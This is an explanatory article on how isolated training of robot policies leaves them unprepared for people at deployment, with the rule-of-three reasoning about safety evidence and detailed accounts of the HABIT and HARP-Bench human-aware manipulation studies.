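# Training robots in isolation and deploying them among people

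## Why robots are trained away from people

In robot learning, machines acquire skills from practice or recorded examples, whereas in older methods an engineer writes the rules of movement by hand. Most robot learning happens away from people, such as behind a fence, at a laboratory table with nobody beside it, or in a computer simulation. These are isolated training environments, where no person or valuable object is within the robot's reach. Deployment is the robot's later use in its intended setting, such as a factory floor, an office, a home or a public event.

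Training a robot in isolation protects people while it learns. But the robot is then deployed without any practice around them, and its good results in an empty room are weak evidence of what it will do when somebody leans across the table.

### Policies, practice and demonstrations

The thing a robot learns is called a policy: the rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. Sensors supply observations, such as camera images and joint angles. The policy maps them to an action, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. In reinforcement learning the robot tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward. The quantity to maximise is normally a discounted sum,

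$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An event that never changes $r_t$ has no influence on what the policy becomes. To find better movements, the algorithm also has to try ones with unknown results, often by adding random noise to the robot's actions. This is called exploration.

Learning from demonstrations avoids much of the random trial and error. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and the policy learns to imitate the recording. Ibarz and colleagues point out that this method is prone to compounding errors, in which a small mistake puts the robot in a situation that the recordings do not cover, and there it makes a bigger mistake.

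Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs are foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of π0, which its developers trained on demonstrations from several types of robot and then refined on high-quality recordings. After that, it could fold laundry and assemble boxes.

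All these methods fit a policy to the situations in its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones where the policy is used, and it need not be dramatic to cause failure. Ibarz and colleagues warn that a policy trained only by day in a room with windows can fail at night.

### Fences, empty tables and simulators

A fenced cell is the simplest form of isolation. A barrier keeps people out of the robot's reach, and if something goes wrong, someone outside presses the emergency stop. Kojima and colleagues observe that in such closed settings, pressing the button more or less ends the incident.

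Laboratories often use an empty workspace instead of a fence. Ibarz and colleagues describe a project in which seven robot arms learned to pick objects out of bins, practising on about 1,000 different items over several months. Software rejected any movement that would take an arm outside the space above its bin. One operator could look after all seven robots, which ran around the clock. While spot-checking the data, the team found very dark images and realised that the ceiling lights had been switching off automatically for part of the night.

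Demonstrations usually come from empty workspaces too, even though a person steers the robot. That person stands clear of the task, and the recording shows only the robot acting. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *HABIT* that developers usually collect robot datasets this way, which produces robot-only data rather than human-present data, in which someone shares the workspace.

Training in a simulator doesn't require a physical robot either. The simulator computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. It can run thousands of copies at once and reset a robot when it falls over.

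### What practice costs

Training by trial and error can damage a robot. Ibarz and colleagues list falls, collisions with obstacles, self-collisions, and jerky motions that wear out motors and gearboxes. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, adds that effective training requires a robot to enter many states that are unsafe for it, where a legged robot is likely to fall. Even gentle work causes wear. In one grasping experiment, wear on the robot's fingers reduced its performance by 5% within 800 grasps.

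Robots are trained away from people because people are easily injured. Eder, Harper and Leonards pointed out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) that reinforcement learning requires a robot to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, which is unacceptable when a person is working closely with the robot while it learns.

Robots also need a lot of practice. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous running on a physical robot, with someone on hand to reset it. Simulation greatly shortens the training time. The 2021 review by Ibarz and colleagues reported that a small four-legged robot could be trained to walk in simulation in two to three hours. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*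 (2025) describes a method for humanoids, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports that training complex control policies now takes minutes on consumer hardware. Nearly all research on walking robots therefore starts in a simulator. Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning on VLAs mostly in simulation, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), because it needs so many samples and because exploration in the real world may be unsafe.

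Training with a real person in the workspace would undo most of these savings. A person can't be sped up a thousand times or copied four thousand times to work in parallel, and someone would have to pay for their time.

### The room that does not match

In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), Held, McCarthy and colleagues described training robots in an isolated environment as common practice. They wrote that if a robot is meant to work around or with people, the training space "would likely not contain any people", so it would not represent the place where the robot must operate. They warned that this difference could lead to unexpected and possibly dangerous behaviour. They did not think simulation would solve the problem, since some differences from reality will probably remain, and a robot that has to relearn its task in the real world may be dangerous while it adapts. They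 proposed starting the robot at low force in any new setting.

Held and colleagues connected their problem to two of the five that Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). "Safe exploration" is the problem of how a learning system can try unfamiliar actions without doing serious or irreversible harm. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. "Robustness to distributional shift" is the problem of how a system can behave well, or at least detect that it is doing badly, when its inputs differ from those in training. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap.

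Training a robot in an empty room nearly solves the problem of safe exploration, because the worst action available there breaks nothing that matters. But the room is safe because it contains no people or valuables, and their absence causes distribution shift when the robot is later deployed among them. Isolation therefore moves the danger from training to deployment. The danger may also be harder to notice there, because a learned system can perform badly on unfamiliar input while its confidence stays high, as Amodei and colleagues stress. They extend the warning to safety checks that depend on learned perception. For example, a check on whether the route ahead is clear can fail silently if the camera image is too unlike the training data.

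Roboticists have also worked hard on another mismatch, the "reality gap" between a simulated robot and a physical one. For legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues traced much of this gap to poor models of the motors and of the delay between sensing and acting. A common countermeasure is domain randomization, in which the simulator varies properties such as friction, lighting and textures from run to run so that the policy has to cope with all of them. These methods work well for what they cover, but they don't add people to the simulation, and even a perfect simulation of an empty laboratory would leave them out.

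### Four things a person adds

The most obvious change people bring is visual. A forearm across the table hides part of the scene, and sleeves, skin and shadows add patterns to the camera image that were absent in training. Ibarz and colleagues concede that skills learned from images in constrained laboratories cope poorly with realistic visual disturbances. VLAs probably cope better, since their broad early training is likely to include many pictures of people. But the robot also needs to learn how to respond to a hand once it recognises one. Song and colleagues point out that a robot cannot learn to pause for a reaching hand "if no hand ever reaches". Robot-only data therefore contain no examples of yielding, which means pausing or drawing back when a person enters the robot's path.

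A person can also change the task. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) notes that most tests of robot manipulation vary the objects, the layout and the instructions, but the robot remains the only agent that alters the workspace. In such tests, the written instruction and the positions of the objects determine what the robot should do. When a person shares the workspace, the goal may change halfway through. The person may finish part of the job, pick up the object the robot was about to grasp, or stand in the arm's path. A policy could identify everything in view correctly and still go wrong by following a plan that no longer applies.

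People also react to the robot. Someone who sees an arm swing towards a cup may snatch the cup away, freeze, or reach in faster to get there first, and the robot's next observation depends on which they do. In an empty room the robot's movements also affect what it senses next, but the physics there does not change, whereas people's responses vary with temperament and change with experience. This complicates the usual mathematical description, in which Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the distribution of situations in training and $p^*$ for the one in use. If people adjust to the policy, $p^*$ shifts every time the engineers change the policy, and a recording of how people moved around last month's version may be a poor guide to how they will move around this month's. Simulated people help only in part. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scripted figures in their simulator do not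 capture the continuous adaptation between a human and a robot.

A robot can also cause harm that its training reward never counted. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward is the same either way. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) has since measured something close to this. Most simulators record whether the robot completed its task but not what it damaged, so the researchers built an add-on that gives the robot and every object a health score, which falls under excessive force, heat or liquid. They then tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, without extra training for the tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of trials, but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of trials, but did so without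 damage in only 8%.

These tests measure damage to objects, and the exact percentages deserve some caution because the health scores come from approximate formulas with thresholds that people set by hand. Still, the gap is very large, and training can narrow it. When Balaji and colleagues trained a policy from scratch to place a plate, it finished the job safely in almost none of its trials if the reward covered only the task, and in more than 80% if the reward also subtracted points for damage. A designer can therefore train a robot to avoid harm that the simulator measures, but a simulator with no person in it can't measure injuries to people.

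These four additions are treated separately because they need different repairs. More varied pictures may help a policy detect an arm in the image, but they will not teach it to drop a plan that the person has already completed. Demonstrations of yielding, recorded with a cooperative colleague, may not hold up with a child who treats the arm's retreat as a game. A policy with excellent perception will still push past somebody's hand if pushing is quicker and does not reduce its reward.

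### What ten thousand harmless episodes prove

Suppose a robot completes 10,000 practice episodes in an empty room and causes no harm in any of them. If an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, a 95% upper bound on its true rate is about $3/n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The derivation is short. Let every episode carry the same probability $p$ of harm. The chance of getting through $n$ episodes without any is $(1-p)^n$. To find the bound, look for the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

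$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. With $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is 0.0003, or 3 harmful episodes in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the robot would have had more than a 95% chance of causing harm at least once during the run. The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and alike, which is only roughly true for physical robots because their fingers wear down and the lights may go off.

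The record contains no episodes with a person in the room. For such episodes the rule therefore has $n = 0$, and $(1-p)^0$ equals 1 whatever $p$ is. The record is equally consistent with a robot that never hurts anyone and one that hurts everyone it meets, so it puts no upper bound on the rate of harm below 100%.

If a person is present in one deployment episode out of five, the overall harm rate is 0.8 times the rate in an empty room plus 0.2 times the rate with a person. The practice run caps the first term at 0.8 × 0.0003, or 0.00024, but the second could be as high as 0.2 because the run puts no limit on the rate with a person. A further million harmless episodes in the empty room would lower the cap on the overall rate by at most 0.00024, whereas 300 harmless episodes with a person present would lower the cap on the rate with a person to about 1 in 100.

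Reweighting the empty-room data cannot make up for the absence of people. Amodei and colleagues discuss a standard technique that weights each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that a situation twice as common in use as in training counts double. They caution that the resulting estimate becomes extremely unreliable unless the two distributions are close. For a situation with a person in it, $p_0(x)$ is zero, so computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and the training data contain no such example to weight.

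Engineers do know things about a robot besides its practice record. An arm with weak motors cannot hit hard under any policy, and Kojima and colleagues describe force-limiting joints and sensors that stop the robot on contact. Such features can justify confidence in the robot, but the 10,000 practice episodes contribute nothing to that confidence.

### When isolation is enough

The rule of three is also a reason not to rush people into the training room. Every episode with a person exposes that person to a robot whose harm rate is unknown, and the robot performs worst early in training. In the bin-picking project, the learned policy was at first too poor to produce useful practice data, so the team used a simple hand-written program for 200,000 grasp attempts, of which 15 to 30% succeeded. The final policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts. Yang reports similar improvement in a four-legged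 robot with a backup controller that took over whenever a fall was near. While the robot was learning an energy-saving walk, the backup was in use about 20% of the time at first and almost never by the end. The robot did not fall while learning that gait, so careful practice on real hardware is possible. However, the experiment defined safety as staying upright and did not address the safety of bystanders.

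Training in isolation also matches deployment when the robot will work in isolation. A robot that learns to empty bins in a closed cell and then does the same job there faces no shift caused by the absence of people during training. Industrial arms have long worked behind fences on this basis. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* is motivated by an even clearer case, in which robots practise in simulation for remote environments. A walking robot on the Moon, for example, will not encounter passers-by.

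The argument for isolated training depends on two conditions: training keeps people away from the unfinished robot, and people stay away from the finished one. In their survey, Kojima and colleagues explain why robots built on foundation models make the second condition harder to meet. Earlier learning robots were good at single tasks but performed too poorly elsewhere to leave closed environments, so people stayed away from them by default. Foundation models make a robot useful for many jobs in places that nobody has prepared for it, and Kojima and colleagues expect such robots in homes, restaurants and public squares. Housework and nursing care often require contact with people. An emergency stop solves less of the problem in those places than in a factory, because somebody still has to help the people affected or clear up broken objects. Kojima and colleagues accept that telling the public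 not to play near robots would prevent some accidents, but it would not remove blind spots or sudden hardware failures.

The missing situations are also hard to add to the training data. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* finds that VLAs do well in controlled settings but face significant safety challenges in unstructured ones. Developers can record demonstrations of dangerous moments, but this is risky because a robot under remote control may not respond safely in time. A maker of general-purpose robots also can't rely on matching the training room to the customer's premises, because the product's appeal is that it should work in rooms its maker has never visited.

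## The HABIT experiment: the same tasks taught with and without a person

On 30 June 2026, Song and colleagues published an experiment that tests what a robot loses by training without people. They taught a robot the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a person at the table, and then put a person in front of both versions. The team came from Config, a South Korean company that sells robot training data, and KAIST, a South Korean university. Their dataset, HABIT (Human-Aware Behavior and Interaction Training), contains 10,563 demonstrations, or 164 hours of recordings, of two robot arms doing 60 tabletop tasks. A person takes part in every demonstration.

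Policies trained on these recordings collided with people less often than policies trained on robot-only data. But the improvement depended on how the robot reacted in the recordings when the person came near. In an early batch, the robot reacted wrongly to the person, and the resulting policy kept running into people.

### Datasets in which only the robot acts

Song and colleagues say that the large public collections of demonstrations share the assumption that the robot is the only active agent in the workspace. They name DROID and BridgeData V2, which cover many scenes and tasks; Open X-Embodiment, which pools demonstrations from many types of robot; and AgiBot World, which offers two-armed manipulation on a large scale. Much of the field builds on these collections, and the survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists Open X-Embodiment, DROID and AgiBot World as standard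 sources of training data for VLAs. If the collections never show a person acting in the robot's workspace, every model that starts from them begins without examples of that situation.

Config has a commercial reason to find fault with existing data. But *Humanoid Everyday* (2025), from the University of Southern California and the Toyota Research Institute, had already criticized the few existing datasets for humanoid robots because they often lack interaction between the robot and a person.

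Developers also train VLAs on videos of people at work, some filmed from the worker's viewpoint. But the person in such a video is doing the task the robot is meant to learn, so the model learns to copy the person's hands rather than stay out of their way.

A few older datasets include both a robot and a person. Song and colleagues describe one in which the person steered the robot as a tool for an assistive task, and another in which the robot followed a fixed script while a person reacted to it. The robot did not respond to a person with their own task in either dataset, so a policy could not learn yielding from them.

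### A person on the other side of the table

HABIT's two robot arms stand 82 cm apart, facing a person across a table. One employee steers the arms with virtual-reality hand controllers while a colleague does the human part of the task. Each episode therefore requires two people, while a robot-only recording needs one. Episodes last just under a minute on average. The policies learn from three cameras, one on each robot wrist and one on a pole between the arms.

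Song and colleagues sort the tasks by the person's role, using categories from earlier research on human-robot interaction. A collaborator shares one job with the robot. In Table Serving, for example, the person brings a napkin to a tray, the robot lifts the bowl and cup off it, the person spreads the napkin, and the robot puts the dishes back. A coworker has a separate job in the same space. In Waste Sorting, the robot clears cans from the table while the person clears everything else, and they often reach for the same spot. A supervisor gives directions. In Food Storage, the person points at one of four containers, and the robot has to put a bread roll in it.

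The robot's typical failure depends on the person's role. Robots working with a collaborator tend to start the next step before the person has finished the last one. Robots working beside a coworker tend to collide, and those working under a supervisor tend to go to the wrong target. The researchers count these failures separately from errors such as a slipped grasp, which could also happen in an empty room.

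Recording with a person within the robot's reach is much less dangerous than letting the robot practise there by trial and error, because an operator chooses every movement. Config's staff still had an emergency stop, safety briefings and a ban on loose accessories. The risk was greater in the tests, when learned policies controlled the robot next to an employee and the task training data for some of those policies included no people.

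### Two training sets for each task

The comparison uses two openly available VLAs. One is π0.5, the successor to π0. Black, Brown and colleagues at Physical Intelligence built it and presented it as a model to deploy in new homes "out-of-the-box". The other is Nvidia's GR00T N1.6.

Song and colleagues picked six of the 60 tasks, two for each role. For four of them, they recorded about 200 episodes with a person and about 200 without. They trained each model on one set or the other for 5,000 steps with identical settings. The two collaborator tasks have no robot-only version because there is nothing to do without a partner. The table gives the amount of training data for each task and the results for π0.5 after training on the episodes with a person.

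| Task | Person's role | Robot-only data | Human-present data | Successes of π0.5 after human-present training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table Serving | Collaborator | none | 206 episodes, 3.34 hours | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Shelf Cleaning | Collaborator | none | 207 episodes, 2.34 hours | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Waste Sorting | Coworker | 202 episodes, 1.58 hours | 189 episodes, 1.65 hours | 13 of 20 (65%) |
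| Box Packaging | Coworker | 212 episodes, 2.66 hours | 203 episodes, 2.73 hours | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Food Storage | Supervisor | 211 episodes, 1.04 hours | 203 episodes, 1.82 hours | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Donut Serving | Supervisor | 204 episodes, 0.94 hours | 204 episodes, 1.66 hours | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The two sets are close in size for the coworker tasks. The supervisor recordings are much longer with a person than without, at about 32 seconds versus 18 in Food Storage, mainly because the robot waits during each episode for the person to point.

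Each policy then ran 20 trials with a person present. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished its task, never collided with the person, and respected the person's part of the work, for instance by choosing the container the person had pointed to. The same employee appeared in all of a task's trials, wearing the shirt colour most common in that task's recordings. In the coworker tasks, the employee picked things up in a preset order. Objects started in nearly the same positions as during data collection. These controls make the policies easier to compare, since a policy can't fail because an object was misplaced, but they also make the test about as easy as it could be with a real person present.

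### What changed with a person in the recordings

Training with a person present raised success rates overall for both models and reduced failures involving people. Collisions became much rarer in Waste Sorting and Box Packaging, and the robot went to the wrong container less often in Food Storage.

The exception was Donut Serving, where policies trained with and without a person did equally well. In this task, the person points to one of four donuts, and the robot has to lift that donut's box onto a tray. Song and colleagues explain that the written instruction already identifies the donut, for example "place the third donut from the left on the tray". A policy can therefore choose correctly while ignoring the person. The scoring also depends on which donut the robot takes, so a robot that grabs the correct box before the person has pointed would still pass.

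This explanation does not fully account for the results, because the instructions for Food Storage number the containers in the same way, and human-present training did help there. Food Storage has an extra stage, in which the robot picks up the bread before turning to the containers, and the pointing hand may help it keep track of the right one. Neither task tests only whether the robot can read a gesture. A test of that would have to leave the number out of the instruction, so that a robot that did not use the hand could only guess.

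The researchers also marked every conflict in videos of the coworker trials, meaning each moment when the person's arm entered the robot's workspace while the robot was acting. After human-present training, π0.5 visibly retreated in all 43 conflicts in Waste Sorting and all 49 in Box Packaging. So its 35% failure rate in Waste Sorting probably comes from clumsy handling of the cans rather than from how it responds to people.

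GR00T N1.6 learned from the same good recordings of yielding but did not always yield. It yielded in 89% of 47 conflicts in Waste Sorting and 95% of 63 in Box Packaging, which leaves about eight collisions in 110 conflicts. One possible cause of the collisions is that the researchers froze GR00T's visual encoder, which processes camera images, and most of its language layers, so only the remaining parts could adapt. Another is that GR00T handled objects less steadily in general.

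Timing differed too. In Shelf Cleaning, the robot dusts a shelf after the person has lifted the objects off it. On average, π0.5 reached the cleared shelf 2.5 seconds after the person finished, and GR00T took 4.4 seconds. These delays are harmless in Shelf Cleaning, but in Table Serving, a person who has to wait seven or eight seconds for GR00T might well decide the robot has stopped and reach in.

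### Pausing and drawing back

In an early version of Waste Sorting, the operators who steered the robot yielded to an approaching person by stopping the arms where they were. Nobody got hurt during the recordings, but the policy trained on them frequently collided with the person. Song and colleagues then told the operators to pull the arms back instead, and the next policy learned to move away from an approaching person.

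Both sets of recordings had a person in every episode, so the person's presence can't explain the difference. Two explanations seem likely. First, a stationary robot arm is still in the way, and a person who keeps working may run into it. Second, stopping is hard to imitate. The correct action during a pause is not to move, but a VLA constantly produces small motions, so it can drift forward while roughly copying the pause. A retreat is a large, distinctive movement that the policy can associate with a person's approaching arm, and even an imperfect copy of it moves the gripper away from the person.

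The supervisor tasks had a different fault. In the first recordings, the person always pointed immediately after the robot received its instruction, so the policy could not learn which of the two was the signal to start. When tested, it began moving before any gesture appeared. The researchers fixed this by varying the delay at random, from zero to 30 seconds in Food Storage. The new policy waited for the gesture even when the person took four minutes to point, eight times the longest delay in its training data. This is good evidence that it had learned to respond to the gesture and not just to wait a typical length of time.

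Operators also had to act only on what they could see. An operator who has recorded the same task fifty times knows that the person will reach for the bottle next and can move the arm aside in advance. Nothing in the camera images then explains the movement, so the policy can't learn when to make it, or it associates the movement with some coincidental feature of the scene, a problem known as causal confusion. If the operator waits until the hand appears, the recording is slightly slower, but a policy can learn from it.

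Song and colleagues conclude that human presence alone is not sufficient, and they credit their results to the whole recording procedure. That is a fair reading, and it narrows the claim in the comparison above, because the two training sets differ both in whether a person is present and in how the operators responded to that person. The study has no full-scale test of a person at the table whom the robot ignores. The account of the pausing policy comes from the team's development notes and gives no trial counts. Even so, it suggests that a company could pay for thousands of hours of recordings with people in them and end up with a robot that still hits people.

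### Unfamiliar clothes, bodies and a second person

A deployed robot will encounter people who look different from the staff who trained it. Song and colleagues tested this by dressing the usual employee in shirt colours absent from the task's training data and by bringing in people the policy had never seen. The three participants were 162 cm and 57 kg, 180 cm and 77 kg, and 170 cm and 120 kg. For each task, they tested the policy with the two people it had not seen.

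Averaged over all six tasks, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 75.8% to 65.0% with new clothing and to 64.2% with new people. Most of the additional failures were ordinary handling errors, which suggests that the policy had tied its handling skills to irrelevant parts of the image, such as the colour of a person's shirt. Yielding remained largely intact, and it is encouraging for safety that avoidance held up better than grasping. Responses to pointing held up less well, and the robots followed gestures to the wrong target more often when people had unfamiliar body shapes.

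Changing the background made little difference. When the researchers hung a nature scene around the workspace, π0.5's success rate stayed at 65% in Waste Sorting and fell from 70% to 65% in Food Storage. The table stayed the same, so this was a weaker test than moving to a new room. The researchers also retrained π0.5 on recordings with blurred faces and got almost identical results. The policy evidently relies on arms and posture. It probably can't detect whether the person is looking at the robot, a cue people routinely use to judge whether someone is about to reach.

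They then had two people stand side by side in Waste Sorting and take turns, with some overlap. The policy, which had been trained with only one person at a time, still succeeded in 65% of trials and avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once. Because they mostly took turns, probably only a minority of the 46 conflicts involved simultaneous reaching, so the collision rate in those conflicts must have been well above the overall 4%. That higher rate is more relevant to kitchens and workshops, where people don't take turns.

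### Waiting for a gesture that never comes

Policies trained only on human-present data also had trouble when nobody was there. In Waste Sorting, the robot did somewhat worse but still finished most trials. In Food Storage, it did nothing useful, because it had learned to wait for a pointing hand and kept waiting when none came. Song and colleagues could not give a success rate for this condition.

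This is the reverse of the usual distribution shift, in which a policy trained without people is deployed among them. This policy had been trained only with a person at the table. A robot that waits is safer than one that carries on, but it is no use to an owner who leaves it to tidy up while they are at work.

Mixing the two kinds of data solved the problem. A version of π0.5 trained on both had the highest success rate in both Waste Sorting and Food Storage, with and without a person. The researchers suggest that robot-only recordings strengthen basic handling and human-present ones add responses to people. The mixed policy got no extra training steps, but it had about twice as many different demonstrations to learn from (391 instead of 189 for Waste Sorting), and some of its advantage may come from that variety. A fairer test would compare it with a policy trained on 391 human-present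 episodes. For a developer who already has a large store of robot-only data, the result suggests that the old recordings are still useful.

### Carrying the habit over to a new task

Nobody can record a person getting in the way of every task a home robot might do, so it would help a great deal if a robot that learned to yield in some tasks also yielded in others. To test this, Song and colleagues first trained π0.5 on up to 100 demonstrations from each of 41 HABIT tasks, none of them among the six test tasks. They then taught it Waste Sorting or Shelf Cleaning with 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations of that task.

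With the broad training, the robot needed far fewer demonstrations of each task. In Waste Sorting, 50 demonstrations after it worked as well as 200 without it. In Shelf Cleaning, a policy trained without it never got beyond 45%, while one trained with it reached 60% with only 100 demonstrations.

It is less clear what carried over from the 41 tasks to the new ones. Both used the same arms, cameras and table, and much of the improvement at small sample sizes came from fewer fumbles, so thousands of robot-only demonstrations on the same equipment might have achieved a good part of it. The demonstrations of the new task also still included a person, so each policy got fresh examples of how to behave around people in that task. The most important case for cost is one where a developer teaches yielding once and then adds new skills from cheap robot-only recordings. The researchers name this as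 a question for future work. A policy might keep its old caution, or it might lose it over a few thousand training steps at an empty table.

### How much twenty trials can show

Twenty trials per condition is a common number in robotics, where each one takes an employee's time and a reset of the table, and Song and colleagues say that running enough of them for formal error estimates would be impractical. But the resulting percentages are rough. Take the 13 successes in 20 for Waste Sorting. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true success rate $p_L$ at which a result of 13 or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

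$$\sum_{k=13}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{20-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L \approx 0.41$$

The upper end, about 85%, is the success rate at which 13 or fewer successes would be equally rare. So the robot's real success rate at this task could be anything from 41% to 85%. For the 17 successes in Box Packaging, the interval is 62% to 97%.

Comparing two such results is even harder. With 20 trials per policy, a policy that succeeds 13 times is significantly better than another at the usual 5% level only if the other succeeds five times or fewer. A single task therefore proves little unless the gap is very large. The stronger evidence for human-present training is its consistency, as collisions fell in both coworker tasks and for two models built by different companies. Retraining with blurred faces also supports it, because this effectively repeated the human-present half of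 the experiment and no task's result changed by more than one trial in 20. But the drop with new clothing, from 91 successes in 120 trials to 78, could be due to chance.

The perfect yielding record also needs careful interpretation. By the rule of three, seeing no collisions in 92 conflicts does not rule out a true rate as high as about 3% per conflict. Box Packaging produces around three conflicts each time, so a robot at that limit would hit the person in roughly one box out of ten. The study counts any collision as a failure regardless of force, so this figure does not estimate injuries, but it is still far too high for a machine that packs boxes all day.

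The 92 conflicts are also a favourable selection, because the researchers counted only those that were complete before anything had gone wrong in a trial. If the robot dropped a stapler and the person reached in afterwards, that conflict was not counted. This may partly explain why π0.5 has 49 recorded conflicts in Box Packaging, when 20 trials with three conflicts each would give about 60. After a fumble, the arm is often in a position that no demonstration covers, and that is also when a helpful person is most likely to reach in.

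All the recordings come from ten operators in one laboratory, each working alone with the robot. The operators were full-time staff who had been through safety briefings and knew what the robot was supposed to do. In the tests, the person followed a prepared sequence. A robot trained in these conditions learns to yield to a cooperative adult who reaches for things at a normal speed. The experiment included no children, no one in a hurry, and no one who changed their mind halfway and grabbed the robot's can.

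Config also has a financial interest in the result. According to TechRound's *Samsung, Hyundai and LG Just Showed You Where Robotics Is Heading*, the company doesn't build robots but collects and prepares the data that manufacturers use to train theirs, and all three of those firms have funded it. Wowtale (2026) puts its total funding at $34 million. Because Config sells recordings, it could benefit from a finding that robots need a new kind that takes two people to make. However, the researchers also published results that don't help Config sell data: the pausing failure, the policy that waited for nothing and the tie in Donut Serving. They publicly released the dataset and training code as well, so a laboratory with a similar pair of robot arms could repeat the comparison with its own staff or with visitors new to the robot.

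## HARP-Bench: robot arms tested around simulated people

Song and colleagues needed an employee at the table for every HABIT trial, which limited them to 20 trials per result. Simulated people make much larger tests practical. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Minnesota and Meta, published HARP-Bench, a benchmark of 37 simulated tasks in which an animated person acts in the workspace while the policy runs. They tested each policy 100 times on every task. Drawing the person slows the simulator from 203 to 90 frames per second, which is still several times faster than real time.

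The best learned policy finished its task without touching the person in 19% of episodes and collided with the person in 21%. A hand-written program with full information about the person succeeded in 99% of episodes and never collided, so the tasks are feasible.

### Helping, interrupting or just standing there

Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks by what the person's activity changes. In the seven cueing tasks, it changes the robot's goal. For example, when a person drinks from a cup, the robot should pick up a mug and pour water into the cup. In the ten contribution tasks, the person does part of the job, such as putting one shoe of a pair into a box, and the robot has to do the rest. In the ten interruption tasks, the person picks up an object that the robot needs, looks at it and puts it back. The robot has to wait and then continue from the object's new position. In the ten co-presence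 tasks, the person does unrelated work nearby and the robot's goal stays the same.

The same ten jobs appear under contribution, interruption and co-presence, so the benchmark covers far fewer than 37 separate skills. But the overlap is useful because it shows what happens to the same job when the person helps, interferes or is just present.

The simulated people have 46 appearances, and their movements come mostly from motion-capture recordings. A script controls when they act. The timing of interruptions depends on the position of the robot's gripper, so the person reaches in just as the robot is about to carry out the relevant step.

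### Success, contact and distance

An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and never touches the person. Zhou and colleagues also report three safety measures. The collision rate is the share of episodes with any contact. The other two use the shortest distance $d_t$ between the robot and the person's body at each time step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps:

$$d_{\min} = \min_t d_t, \qquad v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[d_t < 0.10\text{ m}]$$

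Here $d_{\min}$ is the shortest distance between the robot and the person during the episode, and $v$ is the fraction of the episode that the robot spends within 10 cm of the person. The researchers chose the 10 cm threshold themselves, inspired by an industrial standard on keeping robots and people apart. Staying outside that threshold does not by itself make a robot safe.

These measures capture different behaviour. A robot that brushes a forearm once and withdraws has a collision but a low $v$, while one that hovers 5 cm from somebody's face for ten seconds has a high $v$ and no collision. None of the measures includes speed or force, so a light touch counts the same as a blow.

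### Two programs with the same skills

Besides the learned policies, Zhou and colleagues tested two hand-written programs, which they call experts. Both read the exact object positions from the simulator and use the same task steps, grasps and motion planner. The informed expert also receives the person's pose, the start and end of the person's action, and the correct next step for the robot given that action. The uninformed expert receives only the object positions.

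The informed expert succeeded in 99% of episodes without a collision. The uninformed one succeeded in 48% and collided in 30%. Since the two programs can move equally well, the gap comes from information about the person.

Lacking that information made little difference under co-presence, where the informed expert succeeded in 98% of episodes and the uninformed one in 97%. Success fell from 99% to 54% under contribution, from 99% to 38% under cueing, and from 100% to 0% under interruption. A person busy with other work rarely blocks a well-planned movement, but a plan for grasping a shoe no longer works once someone has picked up the shoe.

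The collisions are just as uneven. Every collision counts as a failure, and the uninformed expert failed in only 28 of the 1,000 co-presence episodes, so at least 1,078 of its roughly 1,106 collisions happened in the other 2,700 episodes. It therefore touched the person in about 40% of the episodes where the person's actions affected the task.

Results also vary between individual tasks. In one cueing task, the person offers the robot a kitchen knife to put away, and the uninformed expert never succeeded. In another, the person carries a plate towards a microwave and the robot has to open the door. The uninformed expert succeeded every time, presumably because opening the door is the right move whether or not the expert takes the plate into account.

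The informed expert shows what is possible with perfect information, but a real robot must work out what a person is doing from camera images, without being told the correct next step. Zhou and colleagues did not test an expert that received the person's pose but not the next step, so their comparison can't separate the value of detecting a person from the value of knowing how to respond.

### Four learned policies

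The team trained four policies on 11,100 demonstrations, 300 per task, recorded from scripted runs in the simulator. Two of the policies, π0 and the much smaller SmolVLA, are VLAs. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are imitation-learning methods without a VLA's broad early training. The table shows their results beside those of the two experts.

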